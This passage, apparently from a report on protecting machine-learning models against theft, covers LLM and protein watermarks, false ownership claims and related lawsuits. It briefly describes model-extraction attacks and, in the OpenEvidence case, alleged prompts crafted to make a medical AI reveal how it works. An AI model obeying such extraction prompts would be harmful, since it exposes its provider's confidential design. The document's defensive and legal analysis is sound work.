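The more serious problem is false accusations. *Holmes* describes three image classifiers trained on different datasets, none copied from another. Dataset inference wrongly identified each of them as stolen. The risk is greatest when two sets of training data are similar, which is common in medicine. Two companies could independently train models on scans of similar patients from the same type of machine, and one might appear to have stolen from the other. Before relying on the test, a provider should try it on models it knows were trained independently on similar scans.

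## Watermarks in generated reports, proteins and molecules

Generating a written report or designing a protein involves dozens or hundreds of small choices, many of which make little difference to the customer. The provider can use a secret key to influence some of those choices and later look for the pattern. Every output then carries the watermark, and the provider does not have to plant false answers. A classifier that returns only a label lacks these small choices, so its provider has to plant wrong answers to trigger inputs instead.

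By itself, such a watermark shows only where a particular report or protein came from. It can expose a stolen model if a copy trained on the marked outputs reproduces the watermark in its own outputs. Researchers call such a watermark inherited, or radioactive. They have demonstrated inheritance for ordinary text and predicted protein structures, but not for radiology reports or small molecules.

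### A secret key that tilts the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and uses these to pick the next token. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues' *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple way to watermark the text. Before each pick, the provider uses the last few tokens and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token.

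Adding 2 to a score multiplies a token's weight by e², or about 7.4. Suppose a model is about to describe a shadow on an X-ray as "small" (40%), "slight" (35%) or "minor" (25%), and only "slight" is green. Its probability rises to

0.35 × 7.4 / (0.35 × 7.4 + 0.40 + 0.25) ≈ 0.80

A reader would not notice, because any of the three words would fit. The key produces different lists after different words, so "slight" does not become unusually common overall.

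Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. In unmarked text, about half the tokens are green. If g of T tokens are green, the number of standard deviations above that expectation is

z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

An unmarked text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 green tokens has a z-score of 5.7, and the chance that an unmarked text would have at least that many is about 8 in a billion.

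Google DeepMind's SynthID Text uses a similar principle. Google explains in its documentation that a pseudorandom function, whose results look random to anyone without the key, adjusts the scores after the model has narrowed the choice to likely tokens. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open sources AI text watermarking for Gemini*, a sentence may contain ten or more adjusted choices and a page may contain hundreds. Longer texts therefore give much stronger evidence of a watermark. At least seven green tokens out of ten would occur by luck 17% of the time, but at least 140 out of 200, the same proportion, would almost never occur by luck.

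People can remove text watermarks by editing or paraphrasing, as SynthID Text's developers acknowledge in Scimex's *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?*

### How a copy picks up the habit

The lists depend only on the key and the preceding tokens, so the same few tokens always lead to the same favoured words. A copy trained on the text learns these preferences, even though its developer never sees the key. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found traces of the watermark in language models trained on marked text.

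A provider can detect a faint trace by collecting more text from the suspected copy. If the copy picks green tokens 55% of the time, 1,600 tokens give a z-score of 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. If it picks them 52% of the time, the provider needs 10,000 tokens for the same score.

This calculation overstates the evidence when phrases repeat, because it treats every token as new. If the words of "no pleural effusion" happen to be green, the phrase will score well whenever anyone writes it, even a radiologist who has never used the model. The provider should therefore count each combination of words only once. It also has to choose how many preceding tokens the key uses. With only one or two, each combination recurs often, which gives the copy more chances to learn the preference but also gives an outsider more chances to notice it.

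### Radiology reports leave little room

Few changes to a text preserve its meaning (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). Radiology reports allow even fewer because they rely on stock phrases. After "no focal", a model might give "consolidation" a probability of 99%. Even if that word is red and all the alternatives are green, the model will still choose it 93% of the time.

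Where the model does have a choice of wording, the alternatives may not be interchangeable. It might assign almost the same probability to "mild" and "moderate" when describing a patient's condition, but a doctor might treat a mild condition differently from a moderate one. A provider could make the watermark safer by limiting it to wording that doctors agree is equivalent, such as "the lungs are clear" and "clear lungs", but this would leave fewer places for the signal.

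Suppose a report has 60 tokens, of which 50 are practically fixed and 10 are free, and the watermark makes 85% of the free ones green. The report will have about 33.5 green tokens instead of 30, which is within the normal variation of about 4. The provider would need about 20 such reports to reach a z-score of 4. If it used its own model to identify the free tokens and counted only those, it would need four. Repeated phrases would raise both report counts.

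A copy's watermark would be fainter, so the provider would need more text to detect it. If the copy chose green for 55% of its free tokens, the provider would need 1,600 of them, or 160 reports. It could probably get that many easily from a rival's commercial service. Stock phrases might even help the copy inherit the watermark. Shen and colleagues copied CheXagent with 1,500 reports, and a common phrase could appear hundreds of times in a set that size, giving the copy many examples of the choice that follows it. But this is speculation until someone tests a watermark on radiology reports.

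Editing by hospitals is less of a problem. A radiologist who rewrites a draft report may weaken the watermark in the patient's record, but someone copying the model trains on its original output.

### Using watermark-style noise to hide a model's size

In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) borrow keyed changes to a model's scores from watermarking to try to stop an attacker from discovering the model's hidden dimension, rather than to trace a copy. The hidden dimension is how many numbers the model uses to represent a text just before it chooses the next token.

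The model calculates its scores as

ℓ = Wᵀh

where h is a list of H numbers, W is a fixed table of weights, and ℓ contains one score per token in the vocabulary. However many lists of scores an attacker collects, they can contain only H independent patterns, because each comes from only H numbers. Counting the patterns therefore reveals H. For Mistral-7B, an open language model, each list has 32,000 scores but there are only 4,096 independent patterns. Major providers have since removed the particular features that the original attack used to recover the scores.

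The defence adds noise calculated from a secret key and the model's internal state. As in Caliber, repeating a query produces the same noise. The best version first transforms the scores without changing their order, then adds noise to a quarter of them. On Mistral-7B, it withstood every attack the team tried and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 57.8% to 56.6%. These experiments do not prove that the defence is secure, and Boyle and colleagues leave further attacks on this version for future research.

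The defence would do little against someone who trains a copy on the model's answers, because this doesn't require knowing the hidden dimension. One of its less successful versions made the same change as the text watermark in the green-and-red example, adding 2 to the scores of half the vocabulary, and the MMLU score dropped to 49.3%. A long text can tolerate such changes because many of its words have good substitutes, but a multiple-choice answer has none, which probably explains much of the drop. A diagnosis given in one word would have the same problem.

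### Marking a protein's sequence or its shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 common types, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A provider can hide a watermark in the order of the amino acids or in the predicted positions of the atoms.

| | Sequence watermark | Coordinate watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which amino acid appears at some positions | Where the atoms are, by a small distance |
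| Most suitable product | A model that designs sequences | A model that predicts or designs 3D structures |
| Present in the manufactured protein | Yes | Not directly, because the protein folds according to its sequence |
| Main risk to the customer | The protein works less well | The predicted shape is less accurate |

A protein sequence can be watermarked much like text, with amino acids in place of words. *Enhancing privacy in biosecurity with watermarked protein design* describes a general method for models that generate proteins one amino acid at a time. The watermark can include information about the designer, and a laboratory can check it locally without revealing the sequence to anyone else.

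The trade-off is that approaches like *Enhancing privacy*'s have far less material to work with than a text watermark. Suppose the key favours half the amino acids at each position, and a marked protein has a favoured one at 65% of positions. A protein of 500 amino acids would have a z of 6.7, which is very strong evidence, but one of 80 would have a z of only 2.7. If someone attached that short protein to an unmarked natural one three times as long, z would fall to 1.3, and the combined protein would look unremarkable.

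### SynthID Bio and its laboratory tests

The best laboratory evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a family of watermarks intended to strengthen biosecurity and scientific integrity. The version for protein sequences works with ProteinMPNN, a common program that chooses amino acids to fit a given backbone, the protein's underlying 3D framework.

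The Russian article *Google встроила водяные знаки прямо в структуру белков, созданных ИИ* (2026) describes how SynthID Bio watermarks proteins. At each position, SynthID Bio uses the key and the previous choices to suggest an amino acid, and ProteinMPNN accepts it only if it suits the structure. To check a protein, the detector measures how often the suggested amino acids appear. The article lists very short proteins and proteins joined to natural ones as weak points, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

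To watermark predicted structures, DeepMind retrained a small part of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules. The modified model marks the coordinates it gives every user. Help Net Security's *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (2026) reports that the predictions stayed as accurate as before and that the watermark survived digital noise and minor changes to the coordinates.

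An obvious objection to sequence watermarks is that changing even one amino acid can ruin a protein. DeepMind tested this with binders, which are proteins designed to attach to a particular target. It chose three targets:

- **VEGF-A**, a protein that stimulates the growth of blood vessels.
- **The receptor-binding domain of the SARS-CoV-2 spike**, the part of the virus that attaches to human cells.
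- **PD-L1**, a protein that some cancers use to avoid attack by the immune system.

On all three, the marked designs did as well as unmarked ones in the share that bound their target, how strongly they bound, and how varied their sequences were. In separate work with the Hie lab at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, DeepMind watermarked the genome of a virus that infects bacteria, and early tests showed the marked viruses still worked.

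These results are encouraging for binders, but the three tests do not cover whether a design is stable, easy to manufacture and unlikely to provoke an immune reaction, as a drug must be. They also do not cover enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions and may depend on the exact arrangement of a few amino acids. Because the tests compare groups of designs, they show that a customer can expect about as many working binders as before, but not that each design would work equally well with and without the watermark.

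DeepMind calls detection near-perfect, but Help Net Security notes that DeepMind's blog post does not give a rate. It is therefore unclear how often the detector would miss a marked protein or flag an unmarked one.

How accurate the detector needs to be depends on the use. SynthID Bio is mainly meant to help companies that make DNA to order, which check orders against lists of known threats. A newly designed toxin may not resemble anything on those lists. If an ordered sequence matches a trusted laboratory's key, the company can be less suspicious. But if the false-positive rate were 0.1% per key, an unmarked protein checked against 100 keys would match at least one about 10% of the time, so the company would need a stricter threshold. Public databases could also use the watermark to label synthetic proteins.

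None of these uses depends on a copied model inheriting the watermark, and Help Net Security mentions no test of whether one would. A copy may plausibly do so, since the sequence version depends on a key and on previous choices, as text watermarks do. A drug-discovery company that wanted to catch copiers would still have to train a copy on marked proteins and test whether it inherits the watermark.

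### MARCO: a protein watermark that copies inherited

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MARCO*, did run that kind of test, using 3D structures. Three of them had also worked on QUEEN.

MARCO is for models that generate structures by diffusion. Such a model starts with a random arrangement and improves it in many steps. At each step it predicts the finished structure, moves part of the way towards the prediction, and tries again. MARCO leaves the provider's model unchanged but adds a second network, the encoder, which slightly moves and rotates the parts of each prediction before the next step. It multiplies these adjustments by

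cos(π(T − t) / 2T)

where t counts down from T to 0. The multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.71 halfway through and 0 at the end. The largest adjustments therefore come while the structure is still rough, which leaves the model many steps in which to build a plausible protein around them.

Another network, the decoder, reads a string of 64 bits from the finished structure. The encoder and decoder train together, and the training penalises five things:

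- **Large adjustments.** The smaller the movements and rotations, the better.
- **Changed distances.** For every pair of amino acids, the penalty is the square of the change in the distance between them. If two were 10 ångströms apart and are now 10.5 apart, the pair adds 0.25 before averaging. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.
- **Changed angles.** For each of two angles that describe how the chain twists, the penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the change. A change of 10 degrees costs 0.015 and one of 60 degrees costs 0.5, so many small twists are cheaper than a large one.
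- **Misread bits.** The decoder has to recover the right string.
- **Visible differences.** A further network tries to tell marked structures from unmarked ones, and the encoder learns to fool it.

The training also rotates, crops or adds noise to about half the structures before the decoder reads them, so that the watermark does not depend on any one part of the protein.

In the main version, the marked structures differed from the unmarked ones by 1.23 ångströms on average. The difference was 1.63 without the penalty for changed distances and 1.56 without the one for angles. Biologists usually regard anything below 2 as a very close match. When the team removed the penalty for misread bits, the decoder reportedly got only 2% of them right, which looks wrong because guessing would give 50%. That figure may be an error or a different kind of measurement.

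To test whether models inherit a watermark from their training data, Chen and colleagues generated watermarked structures from 1,000 protein sequences with RFdiffusion, ESMFold and Chroma. They then trained FrameDiff, FrameFlow and FoldFlow2 on these structures. For every combination of models, the newly trained model's outputs matched at least 90% of the watermark's bits, and the detector recognised at least 99% of the outputs.

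The copies were existing protein models with further training, which is probably how a real copier would make them. But these models could already generate proteins before that training, and the test measured how much of the original's watermark they acquired, not how much of its skill.

A copier may also mix the provider's structures with others from public databases. The team tried this with FrameDiff:

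| Share of training structures with the watermark | Bits matched | Outputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 100% |
| 75% | 88% | 99% |
| 50% | 81% | 92% |
| 25% | 78% | 85% |
| 10% | 73% | 68% |

Even the detection rate in the last row would be enough to identify a copy, because the provider can examine many outputs. It would detect the watermark in about 68 of 100 outputs from the copy, whereas a model trained without the provider's structures should produce hardly any matches. But the lowest share of watermarked training data in the table is 10%. If a copier added 1,000 of the provider's structures to 99,000 public ones, only 1% would carry the watermark, and the team did not test that. Such a copier would also learn less from the provider, unless the purchased structures covered proteins missing from the public data.

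An earlier method, FoldMark, retrains the provider's model to produce marked structures. In a comparison run by MARCO's developers, it preserved protein shape best of the four older watermarks, but copies inherited it far less reliably than they did MARCO's. An independent comparison would be more convincing.

### How often would MARCO accuse an innocent model?

An unmarked structure should match about 32 of the 64 bits by luck, with a standard deviation of 4. MARCO reports a detection when the match is at least three standard deviations above that, which means 44 bits or more. If each bit is like a coin toss, the exact chance of a false match is

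Σ C(64, k) / 2⁶⁴, summed from k = 44 to 64 ≈ 0.00184

or about 1 in 542. The MARCO paper gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, so its stated error rate is too low by almost half. Requiring 45 bits would solve the problem, because the chance would then be about 1 in 1,280.

The difference hardly matters when a provider looks for one watermark in many outputs. It should expect 0.2 false matches among 100 structures from an innocent model, compared with 68 or more from the copies in the table. The difference matters more if the provider gives each customer a different 64-bit string to find out who supplied a copier. With 200 customers, a single unmarked structure would match at least one string about 31% of the time. A threshold of 50 matching bits would reduce this to about 1 in 1,400, and a copy that matches 90% of the bits would still pass easily.

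These calculations assume that the decoder's mistakes are random. If it tends to decode similar proteins in similar ways, false matches could cluster, and checking more structures would help less than expected. Chen and colleagues found no false matches in a test on 100 structures, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A provider would therefore want to test thousands of structures from unrelated models first. It might also register the string beforehand to support a claim of ownership.

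### What a small shift in shape could cost

MARCO has not been tested in the laboratory. Its developers used computer simulations to check whether marked proteins kept their shape, and they have not yet tried to recover the watermark from a physical protein.

The possible harm depends on what the model is for. If it predicts the shape of an existing protein, the watermark changes only the prediction, but chemists use such predictions to judge whether a drug will fit. A hydrogen bond, one of the attractions that hold a drug in place, is roughly 3 ångströms long, so moving the atoms around it by more than 1 ångström could make a good compound look like a bad one. Predicted structures often contain errors of that size already, but the watermark may add to them. The provider could test this by checking whether marked and unmarked structures lead to the same shortlist of compounds.

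A watermark in a newly designed protein can affect what the laboratory makes. The customer usually runs the designed backbone through a program such as ProteinMPNN, which chooses a sequence to fit it, and a slightly different backbone can lead to a different sequence. MARCO partly relies on this for its watermark to persist. In one test, the team converted marked structures to sequences and predicted their shapes again with unmarked models, and the watermark was often still detectable. However, the change in sequence could also change how the protein works. SynthID Bio's successful binder tests do not show whether MARCO's watermark has this effect, because they used a different watermark.

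### Small molecules

Most drugs are much smaller than proteins, so they have less room for a watermark. *Copyright Protection for 3D Molecular Structures with Watermarking* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an earlier method that put 32 bits into a protein with room for 18,500 atoms. At the same density, a molecule of 200 atoms would hold 0.35 bits, less than the one bit needed to record a yes-or-no answer.

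Their own method, MolMark, stores information much more densely by slightly shifting the atoms, mostly the hydrogens. It can store 16 bits, and the decoder reads about 95% of them correctly. In one set of generated molecules, the share of atoms with chemically sensible bonds fell from 99.7% to 97.7%. When the team adapted three image watermarks for molecules, they could read the bits about as accurately, but none of the marked molecules remained stable.

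A 16-bit watermark allows a useful but not conclusive test. If the provider requires at least 15 bits to match, about one in 3,900 unmarked molecules will pass by chance, and about 82% of marked ones will pass, assuming errors in different bits are independent. Checking several molecules would be more reliable.

The evidence that marked molecules still work comes from docking, a computer simulation of how a molecule fits its target. The best binding energy changed from −6.25 to −6.00 kilocalories per mole, which corresponds to about a third weaker binding. This difference may be within the simulation's error, but it could matter to a chemist comparing two similar compounds.

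The larger problem for catching copiers is that the watermark is in the atoms' positions, not in which atoms the molecule contains or how they connect. A laboratory that makes the compound gets the same substance with or without the watermark, so the finished drug does not carry it. Hu and colleagues intended the watermark to show who owns a molecule's digital file or who leaked it. They did not test whether a model trained on watermarked molecules would inherit the watermark.

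### A single number has almost no room

Many drug-discovery models return a single number, such as a probability of 0.37 that a compound is toxic. The provider could hide one bit in the last digit of each answer. For each molecule, a secret key would determine whether that digit should be odd or even, and the provider would change it by one where necessary. Among 5,000 answers from an unrelated model, about 2,500 would match the key, with a standard deviation of about 35. All 5,000 would match if they came from the provider's model, so a complete match would be excellent evidence that a leaked spreadsheet came from that model.

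But a copy would not inherit this watermark. A text watermark favours the same words whenever the same context recurs, so a copy can learn the pattern. Here the key makes the choice of an odd or even last digit look random, so a copy can't learn to predict it from a molecule's structure. The copy's predictions would also typically differ from the original's by much more than 0.01. Its last digits would therefore match the key about half the time, like those of any other model.

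A copy can inherit only a change to the model's outputs that follows a pattern it can learn. For example, the provider could add 0.01 to the toxicity score of every molecule that contains a certain group of atoms. To detect this in a suspected copy, the provider would have to know, to within about 0.01, what an honest rival's model would predict for those molecules. Two toxicity models trained on different experiments will often disagree by more than that. Adding 0.20 would be easier to detect, but the inflated scores would lead chemists to discard safe compounds.

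## Using a watermark as proof of theft

A successful watermark test shows that a suspect model gives answers that an unrelated model would rarely give. This is evidence that the suspect learned from the provider's answers, but it doesn't show who collected them or whether that person broke any rule. To win a claim, the provider needs access to the suspect model, a test that someone else can repeat, proof that the watermark is older than the dispute, and a law or contract that the copier has broken.

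### From a match to evidence

Access is easiest when the suspect model is available to the public, because the provider can open an account like any other customer and send the triggers. If the rival sells only to vetted hospitals, the provider may have to find a hospital willing to help or persuade a court to order access.

The rival can change its model at any time, so the provider should save the inputs, the answers and the dates, ideally with an independent expert watching. The expert can then repeat the test on the suspect model and on several unrelated models. However, anyone who sees the trigger inputs can train a model to stop responding to them. A provider could disclose half of the triggers in the first dispute and keep the rest for the next one.

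The provider can prove the watermark's age with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code. The provider runs the model, the triggers and the secret answers through the function and publishes the code with a trusted timestamp. Nobody can work out the triggers from the code, but if the provider later discloses the files, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the files have not changed. The timestamp also helps when a thief adds a second watermark to a stolen model and claims to own it, because the thief's timestamp will be later.

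### How a dishonest accuser can fool the test

A timestamp does not prove that the accuser chose the test inputs honestly. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an accuser can register inputs that many models for the same task will get wrong in the same way. A model that a competitor later trains independently then gives the same wrong answers.

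The team evaluated six ownership tests, including three described earlier. The table shows results for models that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. In the last column, the innocent model differed from the accuser's in both its training images and its design.

| Method | Honest inputs: highest match by an unrelated model | Honest inputs: lowest match by a copy | Dishonest inputs: match by an innocent model |
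|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary triggers (Adi and colleagues) | 10% | 48% | 94% |
| Entangled watermark | 2% | 64% | 69% |
| DAWN | 1% | 76% | 69% |

With the first two methods, the innocent model looked more like a stolen copy than a real copy did. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service also matched 68% of a dishonest accuser's inputs, enough to exceed every threshold the team considered for these three methods. A false claim can succeed even when the accuser's model is worse than the competitor's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model was 75% accurate could falsely claim ownership of one that was 86.3% accurate.

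Dishonest accusers can also use fingerprints to make false claims of theft. *FIT-Print* (2025) tested three fingerprinting methods and found that when the accuser chose inputs dishonestly, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as models derived from it, or closer. It proposes a fingerprint designed to resist such claims. Dataset inference could go wrong even with an honest accuser. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, an unrelated model scored 90% on the test's scale, while a copy scored 73%.

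The accuser in these experiments had data similar to the suspect's training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that false claims may therefore be impossible against models trained on rare or private data, but they did not test this. Training on a private hospital archive might offer some protection against such claims, though less if public scans from the same type of machine are available.

### Remedies for false claims

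The most practical remedy is for a neutral party to run the accuser's inputs on several models that it knows are independent. If all of them test as stolen, the neutral party should reject the claim. In medicine, that party would need either suitable scans to train such models or existing models with a well-documented history.

A neutral party can also choose the inputs itself. For an ordinary trigger watermark, it would have to choose them before the provider releases the model, and again for each new model, even though most models never end up in a dispute. For many fingerprints, it can wait until someone makes a claim. Neither option works for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' own queries. Customers could sign their queries to show that the provider has not changed them, but a dishonest provider could still have a friendly customer submit prepared ones.

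Higher thresholds make false claims harder, but they also let more copies go undetected. Liu and colleagues' strictest rule sets the threshold at the lowest match among known copies, which they made by retraining the original model. According to the paper's text, false claims still succeeded against all but one method under this rule, but its figures show that DAWN also resisted them in the CIFAR-10 test above. A copy made using only the model's answers would usually have a fainter watermark, which could fall below such a threshold.

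An innocent company could also train its model to resist misleading inputs. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the match from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 3.2 points and made training 3 to 30 times longer. The reduced match was still above 29%, the team's middle threshold for ordinary triggers.

For watermarks in text or proteins, a dishonest accuser could try many secret keys and report only the one that matched. If each key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching by accident, trying 1,000 keys gives a 63% chance of at least one match. Requiring the accuser to register a single key beforehand prevents this. Chen and colleagues' procedure for MARCO derives the watermark from the model's identity and registers a timestamped ownership record before the model generates any marked proteins.

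### Testing 500 suspects

An honest provider can also accuse an innocent company by testing many models. Suppose it tests 500 diagnostic services, none of them copied, and each test has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

If one of the 500 is a copy and the test always catches it, the provider should expect about 1.5 matches, of which only about two-thirds would be correct. To keep the chance of any false match below 1%, each test needs a false-match rate of at most 0.01 / 500, or 1 in 50,000.

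The next table uses the earlier example, in which an innocent model matches each trigger with a probability of 0.1 and a copy does so with a probability of 0.4.

| Matches required | Innocent model passes | At least one false match among 500 | Copy caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 1 in 2,400 | 19% | 58% |
| 10 of 20 | 1 in 140,000 | 0.4% | 24% |
| 30 of 100 | 1 in 41 million | 0.001% | 98.5% |

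Requiring ten matches instead of eight nearly eliminates false accusations but misses three in four copies. Using more triggers solves both problems. The provider could save queries by screening every service with 20 triggers, then retesting only those that match, using a fresh set. But as with query monitoring, the two tests may not be independent, because a model that isn't a copy could match both times if it was built from the same public starting point as the provider's.

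A court should ask how many models the provider tested. A match is stronger evidence if the provider tested only one model, from a company it already suspected for other reasons, than if it found the match by searching through 500 models.

A watermark can also point to the wrong customer when a provider gives each customer a different one to trace who leaked an answer. *FoldMark* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) identified the right user of one protein model, ESMFold, 90% of the time among 1,000 users but only 33% among a million. For another model, FrameDiff, it named the wrong user in about 30% of cases even with 1,000 users. A match with that error rate might justify investigating an account, but it would not justify a lawsuit.

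### Breach of terms

A contract claim is often the simplest, because the provider does not have to prove that anything was secret. The provider has to show that the customer accepted the terms and then broke them.

The terms of AlphaFold Server, Google DeepMind's free web service for using AlphaFold 3, allow only non-commercial use, according to the AlphaFold course from EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute. Users must not put the outputs into docking or screening tools, or use them to train models for predicting biomolecular structures "similar to AlphaFold Server". They may publish, share and adapt the outputs if they follow the terms.

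Google DeepMind's request form for the *AlphaFold 3* parameters contains a similar ban on training and also forbids users from letting others break it. Anyone who shares outputs must include a clear notice of the restrictions. The notice doesn't necessarily bind the recipient to the contract, but it makes it harder for a company that trains on the outputs to say it didn't know about them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* applies the same approach to a model that predicts the effects of genetic variants.

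A ban on training "similar" models clearly covers a rival structure predictor. It may not cover a model that learns something else from the predicted structures, such as which proteins are easy to manufacture, although the ban on commercial use might. A company that sells toxicity predictions could avoid this ambiguity by banning the use of its predictions to train any model without permission.

Fake accounts can strengthen a contract claim. The law firm Orrick (2022) reports that a US district court ruled that the data company hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by directing the creation of fake accounts and copying data as part of its automated collection. An earlier appeal ruling in the same dispute found that the main federal anti-hacking law probably did not cover automated collection from public websites. The result could differ for a paid service behind a login.

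### Trade secrets and Compulife v. Newman

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. For a model, such measures could include hiding the parameters, encrypting the files, limiting staff access and forbidding customers to copy it. The Act prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means, which include misrepresentation and breaching a duty of secrecy. It does not count reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly allows people to study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to.

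A customer who studies answers bought under their own name could therefore argue that this is lawful reverse engineering, but the argument is weaker for someone who got the answers by posing as ten made-up clinics.

The closest ruling is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (Brasher, 2024). Compulife produced life-insurance quotes from an encrypted database, and the public could request individual quotes online. Competitors collected millions of quotes with automated software, far more than a person could gather by hand, and used them on their own websites.

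In an earlier appeal, the court had accepted that the database was a trade secret even though anyone could request a quote. It said that looking up quotes manually would generally be lawful, but that automated collection of large portions of the database could be improper (Proskauer, *wholesale scraping of public data may be trade secret misappropriation*, 2020). In August 2024 the appeals court upheld the finding that the collection in this case was improper, relying partly on a 1970 case in which photographers took aerial pictures of an unfinished chemical plant to learn about a secret process.

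This helps a model provider because selling individual answers does not necessarily give up the secrecy of the model that produces them, and collecting answers in bulk can be unlawful even if collecting one is not. But a court might treat model copying differently, because Compulife's competitors obtained parts of the secret database itself, while a copier uses a model's answers to approximate its behaviour.

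According to the law firm FisherBroyles (2024), the trial court found that the competitors took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, whereas copying the gallbladder-cancer model took only 5,000 answers. The ruling binds federal courts only in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and it sets no threshold for how many answers are too many.

Compulife also had evidence of harm. Its revenue fell, fewer people asked for free trials, and fewer of those who did became paying customers. It won about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages, plus interest. The lawsuit had begun in 2016, so a provider that relies on the courts may wait years for a modest award.

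A watermark could be most useful for proving that a rival used the secret. In February 2026, a judge dismissed a trade-secret lawsuit in which the AI company xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging xAI's employees to take confidential information. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, though the judge allowed it to amend the claim. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that the court never considered how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used any stolen secrets. An inherited watermark can provide some of that proof without access to the internals of the rival's model, but the provider still has to show how the rival got the answers.

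### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

A lawsuit over medical AI might have clarified when questioning an AI becomes theft, but it ended without a decision on that point. OpenEvidence, whose AI answers medical questions for doctors, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts in February 2025. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) also alleged computer fraud, breach of contract, unfair competition and violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which among other things prohibits bypassing certain technical protections.

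Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports OpenEvidence's allegation that Pathway posed as a medical provider in Florida and sent dozens of inputs designed to make the AI reveal how it worked. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argues that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret, and that Pathway had neither misappropriated one nor broken the terms.

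Another competitor, Doximity, then bought Pathway. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity, so in October 2025 it dropped the Pathway case but kept the right to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). On 15 October 2026, all three companies told the judge they had agreed in principle to settle (Manganis, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*, 2026). Five days later, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled.

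The settlement leaves open whether extracting information from a medical AI in this way is misappropriation or lawful reverse engineering. Even a ruling for OpenEvidence might not have helped other providers much, because the reported allegations were about exposing how the product worked rather than training a copy on its diagnoses.

### Copyright is a poor fit

Copyright protects original expression, and most answers from specialist models contain little of it. A toxicity probability or the word "malignant" is closer to a fact than to original expression. US copyright law also requires a human author, so an answer written entirely by a model is not protected.

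The Compulife ruling shows how narrow copyright protection can be even for code that people wrote. The court refused to protect an obvious variable name, "BirthYear", or a standard type of selection button, because there were few practical ways to do the same job. A stock phrase in a radiology report could fail for similar reasons. The trial court had rejected Compulife's whole copyright claim, but the appeals court sent it back because the trial judge had not considered whether the arrangement of the code as a whole was original. The appeals court did not decide that question.

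Copyright might help more against someone who takes the provider's software than against someone who trains a new network on the provider's model's answers, because training a new network need not involve reproducing any of the provider's code.

Related claims may not fill the gap. In the publisher Ziff Davis's lawsuit against OpenAI over AI training, a New York judge ruled that federal copyright law displaced a state-law claim of unjust enrichment. The judge also found that Ziff Davis had not shown that instructions telling automated programs to stay away counted as a technical barrier (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). By the same reasoning, a notice that says "do not train on these answers" may support a contract claim without counting as a technical protection.

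### Copiers whom a court cannot stop

Evidence of theft is most useful against a company with something to lose, such as a rival that sells a diagnostic service under its own name. The rival's customers may leave, and a court can order it to stop.

If someone publishes a stolen model online anonymously, a watermark can show where the model came from but not whom to sue. The provider might persuade the hosting site to remove the file, but other people may already have downloaded it. If the copier is known but has no business or assets in a country whose courts will enforce a judgment, the provider may win in court but collect no damages. The provider could still use the evidence to warn customers or to ask a cloud company to stop hosting the copier's service.

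A fraudster who uses a copy privately may never face a watermark test. The bank sees only the payments the fraudster submits, and it cannot send triggers to a model on someone else's computer. If police later seize the computer, the watermark could support a prosecution, but the money may be gone by then.

### Offering no outside access

Some companies can avoid the problem by not selling their models' answers. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, keeps its drug-design engine, IsoDDE, to itself. Its 27-page report on IsoDDE's performance, published in February 2026, gives little information about how to reproduce the system, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

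Isomorphic can do this because it doesn't depend on fees for individual predictions. It has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions, and it is developing its own drugs. Outsiders can't collect the model's answers, but employees could still steal its files, and any partner allowed to query it directly could try to copy it.

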